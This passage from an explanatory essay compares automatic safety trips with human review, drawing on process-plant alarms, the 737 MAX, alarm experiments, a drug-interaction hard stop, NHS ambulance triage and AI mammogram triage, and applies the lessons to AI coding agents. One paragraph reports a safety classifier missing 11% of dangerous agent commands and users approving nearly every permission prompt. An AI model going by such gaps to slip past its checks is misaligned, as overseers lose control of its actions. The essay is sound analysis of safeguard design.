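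The other cause is a failure of the automatic level control, which happens about once in ten years. Beedle gives no credit to the alarm, which depends on the failed level control, or to the pressure control, which runs on the same control system. That leaves the relief valve and the nine-in-ten chance that nobody is nearby, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year. The two causes together give 0.00012 a year. The company's target is one in a million a year, so it needs a high-pressure trip that fails no more than about once in 120 demands.

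Under industry guidance, an operator could not replace that trip. The Process Safety Leadership Group tells analysts to assume that an ordinary alarm and its operator fail at least one time in ten, unless a formal assessment that includes a study of the human part supports a lower rate. The group also endorses EEMUA's view that a safety function involving an operator cannot qualify for the reliability grade this trip needs, which allows at most one failure in a hundred.

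Even one in ten may be too optimistic. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses from British fuel sites and found that they usually took 0.1 from a standard, without justification or supporting evidence. One site had assumed 0.3, which the reviewers thought reasonable if the operator had nothing else to do at the time.

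In 11 of the 15 analyses, each of the two main layers of protection consisted of an alarm and an operator's response. If the layers are independent and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. But if the same distracted operator is supposed to answer both alarms, both could fail together close to one time in ten. Many of the analyses did not show that their layers were independent. Eleven recommended a more reliable safety system, typically one that closes the valve automatically.

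Chambers and Pearson found similar problems in a second round of analyses. Some sites claimed that their operators made an error only once in a thousand attempts, a rate that HSE's specialists considered very low without strong evidence. One engineer did not know where the company's error figures came from, only that it had always used them. Chambers and Pearson call any measure of operator reliability "at best an estimate", since it can change from hour to hour with fatigue, stress or experience. In 2015, Atkinson was still making the same complaint about the figure of 0.1.

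Beedle worries about the opposite error. If every control loop really failed dangerously once in ten years, a plant with 200 of them would have such a failure every couple of weeks, which seems far too often. His estimates for the vessel vary by a factor of 4,000. Most of that range comes from assumptions about equipment and circumstances, and less from the operator's error rate, so his argument does little to justify the unsupported figures for human error. He also points out that a less powerful pump would eliminate the danger of bursting. The equivalent for a coding agent is to withhold the password to the customer database, so that nobody has to decide whether the agent may delete it.

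### What makes a trip acceptable

A trip can act without approval because people have checked it beforehand and will check it again afterwards. The main conditions are these:

- The trip must lead to a known safe state. Closing a valve leaves a tank full and still. A reactor is harder, because its core goes on producing heat after shutdown, so the IAEA wants the analysis to show that the plant can also remove this heat and limit any release of radioactive material.
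- It must have sensors that do not share a fault with the system it protects. The IAEA's cautious analysis also assumes that one component of the safety system itself fails, in addition to the original fault.
- Staff must test it regularly, because a device that rarely operates can break without anyone noticing. Beedle estimates that operators who use the vessel's pressure control every six weeks would discover faults soon enough to cut its chance of failing when needed from the customary one in ten to about one in a hundred.
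- The plant should measure how often it trips needlessly. The IAEA counts spurious activation among the faults that designers must analyse, and it wants ordinary controls to handle common disturbances without a shutdown where they can.
- Somebody must review what happened. As UKOPA (2025), the British pipeline operators' association, records, the Buncefield investigators recommended that the industry collect data on overfills, equipment failures and alarm defects, look for trends and share the lessons.

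### The Boeing 737 MAX

The original 737 MAX had an automatic response that failed some of these conditions. Its MCAS software moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, as they do before a stall. Boeing added MCAS to make the controls feel the way regulations require, so it was a handling aid rather than an emergency trip, but it also acted on a sign of danger without human approval.

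The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS went wrong. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS was using only the left sensor and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a similar fault on an Ethiopian Airlines flight led to a crash that killed 157 people.

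The pilots could override MCAS with switches on the control wheel that reversed its movements, or with another pair that cut the power to the motor. But if the faulty reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots released the wheel switches. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the failed sensor or the stall, speed and altitude warnings that came with it. The design relied on every crew doing what a different crew had done on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when they met the same fault, cut the power to the motor and landed safely.

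MCAS also had no safe state to reach. Lowering the nose helps an aircraft that is about to stall and endangers one that is climbing normally after take-off. Closing a tank's valve gives people time to work out what happened, but there is no equivalent action for an aircraft in flight. A driverless car has a similar problem after a collision, when pulling over is usually safe but could be disastrous if someone is trapped underneath.

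According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), the redesigned software compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and never so far that the pilots cannot control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Likewise, any design that acts first and has a person review the action straight afterwards must limit the action enough for a slow or confused reviewer to correct it.

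### Software blocks and hotline messages

In a process plant, people review the gravest cases when they design the trip and again after it has acted. For a fuel tank, the design review can decide nearly everything in advance, because overfills are much alike and stopping the flow is almost always right. Even there, Chambers and colleagues note that closing the valve automatically may need careful thought when the fuel is coming from a ship. An AI system's designers have to choose responses for a much wider range of cases, so their advance judgement is less reliable in any one of them.

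| Condition | Blocking a code push | Showing a crisis line's number |
|---|---|---|
| Known safe state | Usually, since the shared code does not change | No, since the user may still be in danger |
| Independent sensors | Partly, if separate software checks the agent | Doubtful, if everything relies on the same conversation |
| Regular testing | Possible with sample commands | Possible with sample conversations |
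| Measured rate of needless responses | Possible if people check a sample of blocks | Possible, but harder to judge from text alone |
| Review afterwards | Easy for the user, who can see the block | Difficult if nobody learns what happened to the user |

A blocked push is the closer match to a closed valve, but other blocks can do damage. For instance, stopping an agent halfway through two linked database changes may leave the records inconsistent.

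The classifier in the Claude Code experiment also had a reliability problem. It let through 11% of the dangerous commands, which is about the failure rate engineers usually assume for an alarm and its operator, and about 13 times the maximum rate acceptable for the trip on Beedle's vessel. An engineer would therefore want another layer behind the classifier, such as a server that independently checks incoming code for secrets.

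The hotline message meets fewer of the conditions. An unnecessary message seldom does much harm, which is a good reason to send it without waiting for a reviewer. A second classifier reading the same conversation would add little independence, because both classifiers might misclassify the same joke or miss the same hint. The message also protects the user only if they notice it, decide that it applies to them, and make the call, perhaps during a crisis. An engineer would call it an alarm whose operator is the person in danger, and the system still needs a plan for when that person does not respond.

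## Experiments on graded alarms and prescribing blocks

In experiments, the rate at which operators fail to answer alarms varies greatly, although engineers usually assume it is one in ten. The rate depends on how often the alarm has been right before and whether the operator can check it. People who have had many false alarms respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

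One proposed remedy is the likelihood alarm. Unlike an ordinary alarm, which is either on or off, it has at least three states, such as green for normal operation, amber when something may be wrong, and red when something almost certainly is. These states resemble the bands of a three-band design, except that a person decides what to do about the red cases as well as the amber ones. The experiments therefore give some idea of how people treat a top band when the decision is left to them.

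### Amber warnings and red alarms

Most of these experiments come from one group of psychologists in Berlin, who use a simulated chemical plant. Participants do sums to order supplies while an automatic monitor inspects containers of finished product, one every few seconds. When the monitor signals a fault, the participant can click to repair the container or let it pass. In a typical version, each correct order earns 1.5 points and each wrong decision about a container loses 2, so participants have to divide their attention between the orders and the alarms.

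*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, describes an earlier comparison of this kind. It had 60 participants, and about 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. Half the participants had an ordinary alarm, which went off 68 times per 100 containers and was right 43% of the time. For the other half, the monitor split the same 68 signals into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms. Half of each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

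| Signal | How often it was right | Repaired, when nobody could check | Repaired without checking, when people could check | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red alarm | 43% | About 70% | 1% | 92% |
| Amber warning | 29% | 31% | 1% | 92% |
| Red alarm in the graded system | 88% | 99% | 63% | 37% |

People checked the alarm's middle stage and mostly obeyed the top, red stage, though they still opened the picture for more than a third of red alarms. The graded alarm led to fewer wrong decisions among people who could not check. When checking was possible, people with the graded alarm completed more orders with no measurable loss of accuracy, because skipping most of the red checks saved them time. However, the check was unusually easy, since the picture showed 15 marks for a sound container and 16 for a faulty one.

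The amber band was the weak point because its warnings, though usually wrong, were so numerous that they covered about 15 faulty containers, against 14 for the red alarms. In Wiczorek and colleagues' own experiment, 44 students worked without any means of checking. Those with an ordinary alarm repaired 38 of the 68 containers it flagged. Those with a three-stage alarm repaired all 16 red ones but only 12 of the 52 amber ones. They made fewer needless repairs than the first group and missed about as many faulty containers. A third group, whose amber band was split in two, repaired 12 of the 18 containers with the more reliable amber warning, which was right half the time, and 1 of the 34 with the less reliable one.

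Grading the alarm moved the cry-wolf effect into the lower bands without removing it. A designer who automates the top band and relies on people for everything below it could face the same problem, because the middle band may contain as much danger as the top one and people may take its alarms much less seriously.

In a later experiment from the same laboratory, with 60 students who could not check the alarms, an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold led to the fewest misses. It was right 69% of the time. It stayed silent for more faults than the other systems did, but participants obeyed nearly all of its alarms, so they missed fewer faults overall. The three-stage alarm did not do significantly better than a sensitive ordinary one. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, also found no advantage for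 graded alarms once checking became more burdensome. The evidence that grading improves accuracy is therefore mixed, but studies more consistently find that people obey red alarms and hesitate over amber ones.

### The chance to check

A person who repairs every container under a red light does what a fixed response would do, only more slowly. Whether people add anything depends on what they can find out. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on this with 256 participants.

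Every participant used the same detector, which flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% (when about 5% of containers were faulty) to 90% (when about 82% were). Each participant worked at one of five such levels, after practicing on 100 containers with feedback and seeing a table of the alarm's true record.

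In the first experiment, 56 people had no way to check whether an alarm was right. When 70% or 90% of alarms were right, 16 of 21 participants obeyed nearly all of them. When half or fewer were right, 16 of 35 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Ignoring them made sense under this scoring, which penalised misses and false alarms equally. If 30% of alarms are right, ignoring all of them gives the correct decision 70% of the time. Obeying a random 30% of them, which is roughly what some participants did, gives the correct decision 58% of the time.

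In the second experiment, 80 people could check alarms, but each check took about eight seconds away from the ordering job. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. People checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false. They obeyed more often than they checked only when nine in ten were right. The table compares their accuracy with the best possible accuracy from treating every alarm the same way.

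| Alarms that were right | Best rule without checking | Correct decisions under that rule | Correct decisions by people who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore every alarm | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | Ignore every alarm | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | Obey every alarm | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | Obey every alarm | 90% | 87% |

At the top alarm level, people with access to perfect information did slightly worse than a machine that repaired every flagged container would have. Obeying false alarms can account for at most 10 of their 13 percentage points of error, so they must also have left some true alarms unanswered, probably because they were busy. A three-point gap between an experiment and a calculation is weak evidence, but it agrees with the cost model, in which review helps most when the answer is in doubt and can do harm when the alarm is nearly always right.

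Checking also lowered output when half or fewer of the alarms were right. People who could check completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

The third experiment (60 people) raised the time for a check to about 14 seconds, which reduced checking only a little. The fourth (another 60) kept the short check but added a third job, opening and closing valves in sequence, which changed behaviour much more. People ignored most alarms when 10% were right, mainly checked them when 30% or 50% were right, and mainly obeyed them when 70% or 90% were right. Across the groups, these busier people's responses came close to a three-band design, though nobody had told them to respond that way.

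Their bands were lopsided, however. Obeying an alarm that is right 70% of the time carries the same risk of error as ignoring one that is right 30% of the time, yet people checked the second kind far more. They seemed readier to risk a needless repair than a miss, although both lost them the same number of points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses feel worse, or that people generally forgive a mistake more easily when it comes from acting on an alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer also found, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, that when the situation seemed risky, an alarm prone to false alarms led people to re-check more often, whether or not it had sounded.

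When more than half of the alarms are right and nobody can check them, Manzey and colleagues see "no real need to keep human operators in the loop" and recommend automating the response. The threshold is one half because misses and false alarms carried equal penalties. It would be much lower if a miss did far more harm than a false alarm, and for such settings they recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots have for collision warnings. The condition that nobody can check the alarm holds for an icing alert in a cockpit but not for most blocked code pushes, because a programmer can read their contents.

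An AI system that states its confidence resembles a likelihood alarm with finer grades, and people may well respond to it in the same way, obeying the recommendations marked as nearly certain and checking the doubtful ones. But the participants in Berlin knew how reliable each light was, because the researchers had told them and let them practise. A language model's stated confidence can be far from its real accuracy, and someone who sees a serious case once a month gets little feedback that would reveal this. In the laboratory, a wrong decision also cost the student about four euro cents, and a check took seconds and always gave the right answer. Checking an AI system's claim that a customer is a fraudster might take an afternoon and still not show whether the claim is true.

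### Airport screeners and the red frame

Experiments with professionals and realistic images are a better test. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 airport security screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images of cabin bags, with up to 15 seconds per image. An explosives detector drew a red frame around anything that looked like a bomb. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 wrong frames, so 60% of its alarms were right.

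The three groups of screeners differed only in where the wrong frames appeared. In one group, they were all on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife somewhere outside the frame, an error the researchers call a miscue. The third group had an equal mixture of the two.

The screeners judged the frames well, accepting correct ones far more often than wrong ones. They found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, although the detector had framed only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least six in ten of the bombs that the detector missed. But screeners in the two groups with miscues missed more knives, and the gap between groups was about eight percentage points. They may have stopped searching the rest of the bag after dismissing the frame.

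Huegli and colleagues conclude that airports should consider "automated decision", or clear instructions with the same effect. Every framed bag would go to a second search, whatever the first screener thought of the frame. A different screener would then swab the bag for traces of explosives or open it by hand, so the policy is closer to automatic referral for human review than to an automatic ban. The first screener would still check every image for guns, knives and any bombs the detector missed.

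The experiment did not test this arrangement, so the case for it is indirect but plausible, because someone who opens a bag after a false bomb alarm has a good chance of finding the knife. Screeners would have to search more bags. Detectors of the type in the study raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags, though Huegli and colleagues expect that newer scanners, with rates of 5% or less, would need no extra staff. Many of the effects were small, and all the screeners came from one airport. Prohibited items appeared in 24% of the test images, but at real checkpoints the rate is only 2% to 4%, even after airports add fake ones. The researchers expect miscues to do more damage when real targets are that rare.

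Someone reviewing a coding agent's work might be distracted in a similar way. If the software flags a possible password in a push, the reviewer may confirm that the password is a dummy value and approve the push without noticing that it also deletes a table of customer records.

### A block on two drugs

Hospitals have tried something closer to a top band with a fixed response. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the ordering software normally shows a warning, and the doctor normally dismisses it. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) reports that clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 such alerts. A systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, cites a range of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts in general. Some of those overrides are sensible, since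 many alerts have little clinical relevance. Clinicians evidently don't obey a "high priority" label the way people in Berlin obeyed the red light, which was right 88% of the time.

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested what happens when prescribing software blocks an order. The researchers chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both greatly raises the risk of bleeding. Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, which runs the two Philadelphia hospitals where the trial took place.

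The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the combination, as was already the practice. In the other group, the clinician saw a message that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past this block by entering one particular reason for the antibiotic, the prevention of a type of pneumonia, or could bypass the software by calling the pharmacist. The block was called a "nearly hard stop" because of these two exceptions.

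The trial began in August 2006. Over six months, the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and the researchers analysed 342 alerts. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%) and after 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%).

The trial stopped early, in February 2007, because four patients in the group with the block had delays in getting a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The hospitals abandoned the block.

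The ethics board first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group's patients would be unethical. It then allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitor it for harm, and that monitoring revealed the delays.

The block worked as its designers intended in most cases but failed in some of the exceptions. Applying the difference between the groups to 194 blocks gives a rough estimate of 85 orders that clinicians dropped but would otherwise have repeated. If a delay like those the four patients suffered is as bad as a serious bleed, the combination would have had to cause such a bleed in more than about one in twenty of those 85 cases for the block to do more good than harm. The main result cannot show whether the combination would have caused that many, because it counts orders rather than bleeds. It also counts some failures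 as successes, since a clinician who gives up on a drug that the patient needs has not reordered it within ten minutes.

This block did well on the first of the three questions to ask about a top band, because the combination really was dangerous. But some patients had no time to spare, and for some the refusal was the wrong response because going without the drug was more dangerous. In the cost model, the loss from a false alarm was small for a patient who could take another antibiotic and large for one who could not, but the designers applied one rule to both. They had written one exception into the software and provided a phone line to a person for others. Delays still happened, perhaps because busy clinicians who read that an order is impossible do not always think to call.

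This evidence covers one pair of drugs in two hospitals, and four cases are too few to give a reliable rate of harm. The pair also suited a fixed rule, because pharmacists understand the interaction well and the software could detect it exactly from two entries in a patient's record. An AI system that blocks "dangerous" requests has to infer the danger from language. Its designers may also be slower to learn of exceptions, because hospitals see what happens to their patients and AI companies usually don't see what happens to their users.

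### Softer alerts and other hard stops

If a block is too strict, the obvious compromise is a warning that the clinician has to answer. The same group tested this in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), using another risky combination, warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Some clinicians received a customised alert that required a response, and the others received the commercial software's passive alert. The customised alert did no better. In both groups, clinicians dropped the order after only about a quarter of the alerts. Requiring a response apparently did not get them to reconsider, which fits the behaviour of the Claude Code users who approve nearly every prompt.

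A 2018 systematic review examined hard stops in medical software. According to TechTarget, three of the four studies that compared hard stops with softer alerts found that hard stops better achieved the intended result. Of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care, 11 reported an improvement in what the stop was meant to change, and half of those that measured patients' health found a benefit. The improvements included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Eleven studies in the review also reported unintended effects.

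Those counts are evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do, but weaker evidence that patients end up better off. They do not show how large the benefits were or how serious the side effects were. They also combine different kinds of stop. If a stop blocks a scan that a patient with back pain probably does not need, there is plenty of time to reverse the decision, but there may not be if it blocks an antibiotic for someone with a dangerous infection.

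After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals kept the pharmacist's telephone call. When a prescriber ordered both drugs, a pharmacist called to ask whether the prescription should change. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, in some cases rightly, as with certain HIV patients. The arrangement looks weak in the trial, where it produced the desired response 13.5% of the time. But a ten-minute limit is a poor way to measure the effect of a telephone call, because the pharmacist may call later than that, and the pharmacist and prescriber may agree that the patient needs both drugs.

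## Clinical triage in operation: ambulances, heart attacks and mammograms

The block on warfarin and an antibiotic kept clinicians from giving a drug, but in emergency care and cancer screening, the fixed response to the most serious cases more often brings a clinician to the patient. An ambulance sets off for a cardiac arrest before any nurse or paramedic has reviewed the call. Skipping that telephone review lets the crew judge the case at the patient's side sooner.

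### Who gets an ambulance at once

In England, call handlers without clinical training answer 999 calls for an ambulance. They read out scripted questions, and approved software turns the answers into a code in one of four main categories. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) gives the response standards and the rules on when a clinician may review a call before an ambulance is sent.

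| Type of call | Average response | Nine in ten within | Clinician's review before dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1, life-threatening | 7 minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| Category 2, gravest codes | 18 minutes | 40 minutes | No, except under severe pressure |
| Category 2, other codes | 18 minutes | 40 minutes | Yes, normally within 15 minutes |
| Category 3, urgent | No standard | 2 hours | Possible, sometimes after a queue |
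| Category 4, less urgent | No standard | 3 hours | Possible, sometimes after a queue |

Category 2 covers 51% of incidents, from fairly minor complaints to suspected strokes and heart attacks, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. A national advisory group has therefore split the category's codes. Calls with the most serious codes go straight to the dispatchers. For the rest, a clinician called a navigator reviews the record and picks out patients for another clinician to phone. That second clinician may confirm that an ambulance is needed or direct the patient to a GP, an urgent treatment centre or care at home.

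NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) also allows call handlers to close some of the least serious calls themselves, where local arrangements permit. The result is close to a three-band design in which clinicians review the middle band. The top band's response is fixed in that no clinician has to approve it, although dispatchers still choose the vehicle. "Immediate" dispatch can also involve a wait, since patients in the most serious part of Category 2 get an ambulance as soon as one is available, according to East of England Ambulance Service's *Changing our response to C2 calls* (2023).

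Even the script can take too long for a suspected cardiac arrest, so call handlers begin with a few questions to identify the most urgent calls. They tell bystanders how to resuscitate the patient and where to collect a defibrillator, so that somebody is helping before the ambulance arrives.

### What a few minutes of triage save

Ambulance services used to send vehicles before they knew much about the problem, and sometimes sent several to one patient so that the first to arrive would "stop the clock" on a response target. In pilots that began in October 2015, they allowed more time to assess every call except those that the opening questions had marked as most urgent. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared the pilot sites with control sites and concluded that triage should take up to 240 seconds in total before a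 vehicle leaves.

Of 30 performance measures, 23 improved and two got worse, both for lower-priority calls. Turner and colleagues estimated that the change could free the equivalent of 10,243 vehicles a week across England for other calls. No serious incident was linked to the change in weekly safety reports. In most services, about 75% of the most urgent calls and cardiac arrests were picked out with the opening questions, and a vehicle left before the main triage began. The rest had to wait for at least part of the main triage.

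The control sites make this better evidence than a year-to-year comparison. But the study measured vehicle use and response times far more closely than patient outcomes. When services later introduced new call categories, there was no comparison group, and Turner and colleagues said they could not tell whether the new categories were better or worse than the old ones.

Clinicians began reviewing Category 2 calls later. NHS England told the health service journal HSJ (2023) that a pilot reduced ambulance journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents. Staff judged about 40% of Category 2 calls suitable for review. Three trusts, in London, the South West and the East Midlands, still sent an ambulance as soon as one was free, even if the clinician had not finished. West Midlands began holding some ambulances back for up to 23 minutes.

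In the London and West Midlands trials, clinicians advised nearly half of the patients they called back to seek help elsewhere, according to The Independent's *Some ambulance callers to be told to visit urgent clinic or GP*. If clinicians had reached every suitable patient and redirected half, about a fifth of Category 2 patients would have gone without an ambulance. The 4% figure is much lower partly because some ambulances arrived before the clinician had finished. It may also include journeys in other categories.

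The trusts' rules differ on whether an ambulance should wait for clinical review. SECAmb's *C2 Segmentation Training*, a set of slides for ambulance staff in south-east England, instructs dispatchers to send any available ambulance even if a call is awaiting review. The clinician can keep talking to the patient while the crew is on its way. This adds no delay but saves less ambulance time. Under the 2026 national rules, dispatchers instead hold a suitable call for up to 5 minutes while the navigator looks at it, and for another 10 if the navigator passes it on. If nobody has begun the review by then, the call normally returns to its original place in the queue, which is safer than leaving the patient to wait for a reviewer.

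How much the hold delays an ambulance depends on the queue. If no ambulance would have been free for 25 minutes, a 15-minute review adds no delay, because the call keeps its place in the queue. If one is free now, the patient may wait 15 minutes longer, which is almost the whole 18 minutes the standard allows. In practice there is often a queue. The average Category 2 response had been under 30 minutes only since December 2025, according to *National Ambulance Data Full Data to March 2026* (Association of Ambulance Chief Executives, 2026).

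When a service declares extreme pressure, it may hold calls for up to 10 minutes and then another 30, and clinicians may review Category 2 codes that normally skip review. In the queue model, by contrast, a backlog made review less worthwhile because the reviewer's time was the scarce resource. Here the scarce resource is the ambulance, and each one that a clinician saves can go to somebody else.

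Clinicians review ambulance calls mainly to find false alarms. NHS England says that treating patients by telephone lets services keep emergency ambulances for the sickest. West Midlands increased its clinical control-room team from 25 to 152 and was handling about 18% of patients without sending a crew, according to the care regulator CQC's *West Midlands Ambulance Service University NHS Foundation Trust Inspection report* (2024). Clinicians may notice during a call that a patient is unexpectedly sick, but the scheme selects calls in which an ambulance may be unnecessary, so false alarms are common among the calls they review.

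Wales has chosen to review calls nearer the top of the priority scale. Swinburn (2026) explains in a presentation on the Welsh service that its old "Red" category had become too broad and wasted resources. In a year-long pilot from July 2025, cardiac arrest was to have its own category. For the other conditions that used to be Red, a clinician may listen to the call live or review it immediately afterwards to decide whether the patient needs someone in person immediately. Listening live adds almost no delay, but the service needs enough clinicians to do it.

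### The later safety record

Response times have improved as telephone care has grown. AACE reports that services treated 70% more patients a day by telephone in March 2026 than in March 2023. London Ambulance Service's *Hear and treat frees up thousands of hours for ambulance crews* (2025) partly credits telephone care for a Category 2 response more than four minutes faster than a year earlier. But ambulances were also waiting less time outside hospitals to hand over patients. Across England, handover delays of more than ten hours fell by 91% in the year to March 2026. The national figures don't show how much of the improvement came from clinicians' calls and how much from crews leaving hospital sooner.

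The government did not try to separate them either. In *Ambulance Services*, Smyth (2025) answered a parliamentary question for the health department, saying it had not assessed the merits of rolling out the London and West Midlands pilots nationally. Trusts in other regions had been adopting the scheme since 2023.

A report of "no adverse incidents" is reassuring only if the pilot was large and somebody would have noticed any harm. If a service redirected 3,000 patients and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in a thousand. A patient who follows advice to see a GP and collapses two days later may never appear in the ambulance service's incident reports.

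Coroners have found deaths after delayed reviews in Categories 3 and 4. These cases do not test the Category 2 scheme, but they show what can go wrong when a call has to wait for a clinician:

- In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Philip Ross*, the coroner found that the South East Coast service had missed its 90-minute aim for reviewing a call and had produced no evidence that it usually met it.
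- A woman with type 1 diabetes in the West Midlands waited 10 hours for a clinical assessment, according to Patient Safety Learning's *New triage policy implicated in 44 year old’s death*.
- The script told callers that an ambulance was being arranged when the call had not yet joined the dispatch queue, as the coroner heard in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Daniel Forrest*. Families who believe that help is coming may not look for another way to get to hospital.

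Other patients died after the script itself under-triaged them. *Miles Robinson* (Reeves, 2025) describes a 66-year-old man with chest pain who thought he was having a heart attack. The script's questions had no place for that information, and the service wrongly put him in Category 3. Facing a long wait, he took a taxi to an urgent treatment centre, where his heart stopped. Even with the right answers, a conscious patient with chest pain could be placed no higher than Category 2, and the coroner thought this limit might itself be a risk.

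*Aran Bradbury* (Leach, 2024) describes an emergency call in which the handler asked the right questions and an auditor confirmed the code. The patient had a reduced level of consciousness and a history of mental illness, which gave a Category 3 code. He might also have taken drugs, which would have led to Category 2, but the software did not check for the second code once it had found the first. An ambulance arrived about two hours after the call. A rule that applied the most urgent matching code would have avoided this problem. Claude Code does something similar when it checks its deny rules before its allow rules.

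Coroners investigate deaths one at a time, so their reports cannot establish how often such errors happen or how many lives faster dispatch saves elsewhere. But the reports do show that a reviewer who checked only the top band would not have helped these patients, because the software had put them in lower bands.

### Calling the catheter team

In the most urgent common type of heart attack, known as STEMI, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart. Heart muscle keeps dying until a specialist team reopens the artery, usually by threading a thin tube to the blockage and inflating a balloon. At night the team may be at home. In many hospitals, an emergency doctor who saw the STEMI pattern on a heart tracing used to consult a cardiologist, who decided whether to call the team in. Alternatively, the emergency doctor can call in the team directly, sometimes based on a tracing sent by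 paramedics from the ambulance.

Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Strategies for Reducing the Door-to-Balloon Time in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, surveyed 365 American hospitals to find out which practices went with faster treatment. After allowing for other differences, hospitals opened arteries an average of 8.2 minutes sooner where emergency doctors could activate the catheterization team. The difference was 13.8 minutes where a single call to an operator summoned everyone, and 15.4 minutes where staff summoned the team while the patient was still in the ambulance.

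The survey compared different hospitals, so some of these minutes may reflect better organisation in general. It also found that always having a cardiologist on site was associated with a saving of 14.6 minutes. A hospital can therefore remove the delay by skipping the cardiologist's approval or by keeping a cardiologist on site, though paying for one overnight is expensive.

Larson and colleagues (2007), in *"False-Positive" Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory Activation*, counted needless procedures. Among 1,345 patients in a Minnesota network, 14% had no blocked artery that could explain the alarm, and 9.5% had no significant coronary disease. Some of them had another heart condition that needed attention. McCabe and colleagues (2012), in *Prevalence and Factors Associated With False-Positive ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction Diagnoses*, found a false-positive rate of 36% among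 411 patients at two other American hospitals, using a broader definition that included patients who never had the procedure.

At Larson's rate, about six patients with a real blockage get faster treatment for each false alarm. If each patient gains 8.2 minutes, that adds up to about 50 minutes of earlier treatment per false alarm. At McCabe's rate, the total is about 15 minutes. Both figures make the emergency doctors' decisions look worse than they were, because a cardiologist looking at the same misleading tracing would have approved some of the same false alarms.

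The number of lives these minutes save is harder to establish. Menees and colleagues (2013), in *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality among Patients Undergoing Primary PCI*, found that the typical time in American hospitals fell from 83 minutes to 67 over about four years, while the in-hospital death rate hardly changed, going from 4.8% to 4.7%. Nallamothu and colleagues (2015), in *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention over time*, argued that the overall figure was misleading because hospitals had begun to treat more high-risk patients. Patients treated sooner were still less likely to die. When the mix of patients changes, a before-and-after comparison can hide a real benefit or show one that doesn't exist.

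Skipping the cardiologist's approval also leaves a later check in place, because a cardiologist sees the patient before inserting the catheter and can cancel the procedure if the history or a new tracing does not fit a heart attack. The hospital has then woken a team and perhaps delayed another patient, but nobody has had an unnecessary procedure. This check did not stop every false alarm among Larson's patients, since an X-ray of the arteries is often the only way to be sure.

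### A simulated three-band design for mammograms

Breast screening is less urgent but has far better records of what each score band contains. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and recall a woman for further tests if they see something suspicious. Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a three-band alternative in *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, using 114,421 screenings from the Copenhagen region in 2014 and 2015.

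An AI system scored each screening from 0 to 10. In the simulation, no radiologist read screenings that scored below 5 or above a high "recall threshold". Women whose scores were above that threshold went straight to further tests. Two radiologists read every screening in between. The records included 791 cancers found at the original screening and 327 "interval" cancers, which were diagnosed between screening rounds.

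| Measure | Two radiologists for everyone | Simulated three-band design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 70.8% (791 of 1,118) | 69.7% (779 of 1,118) |
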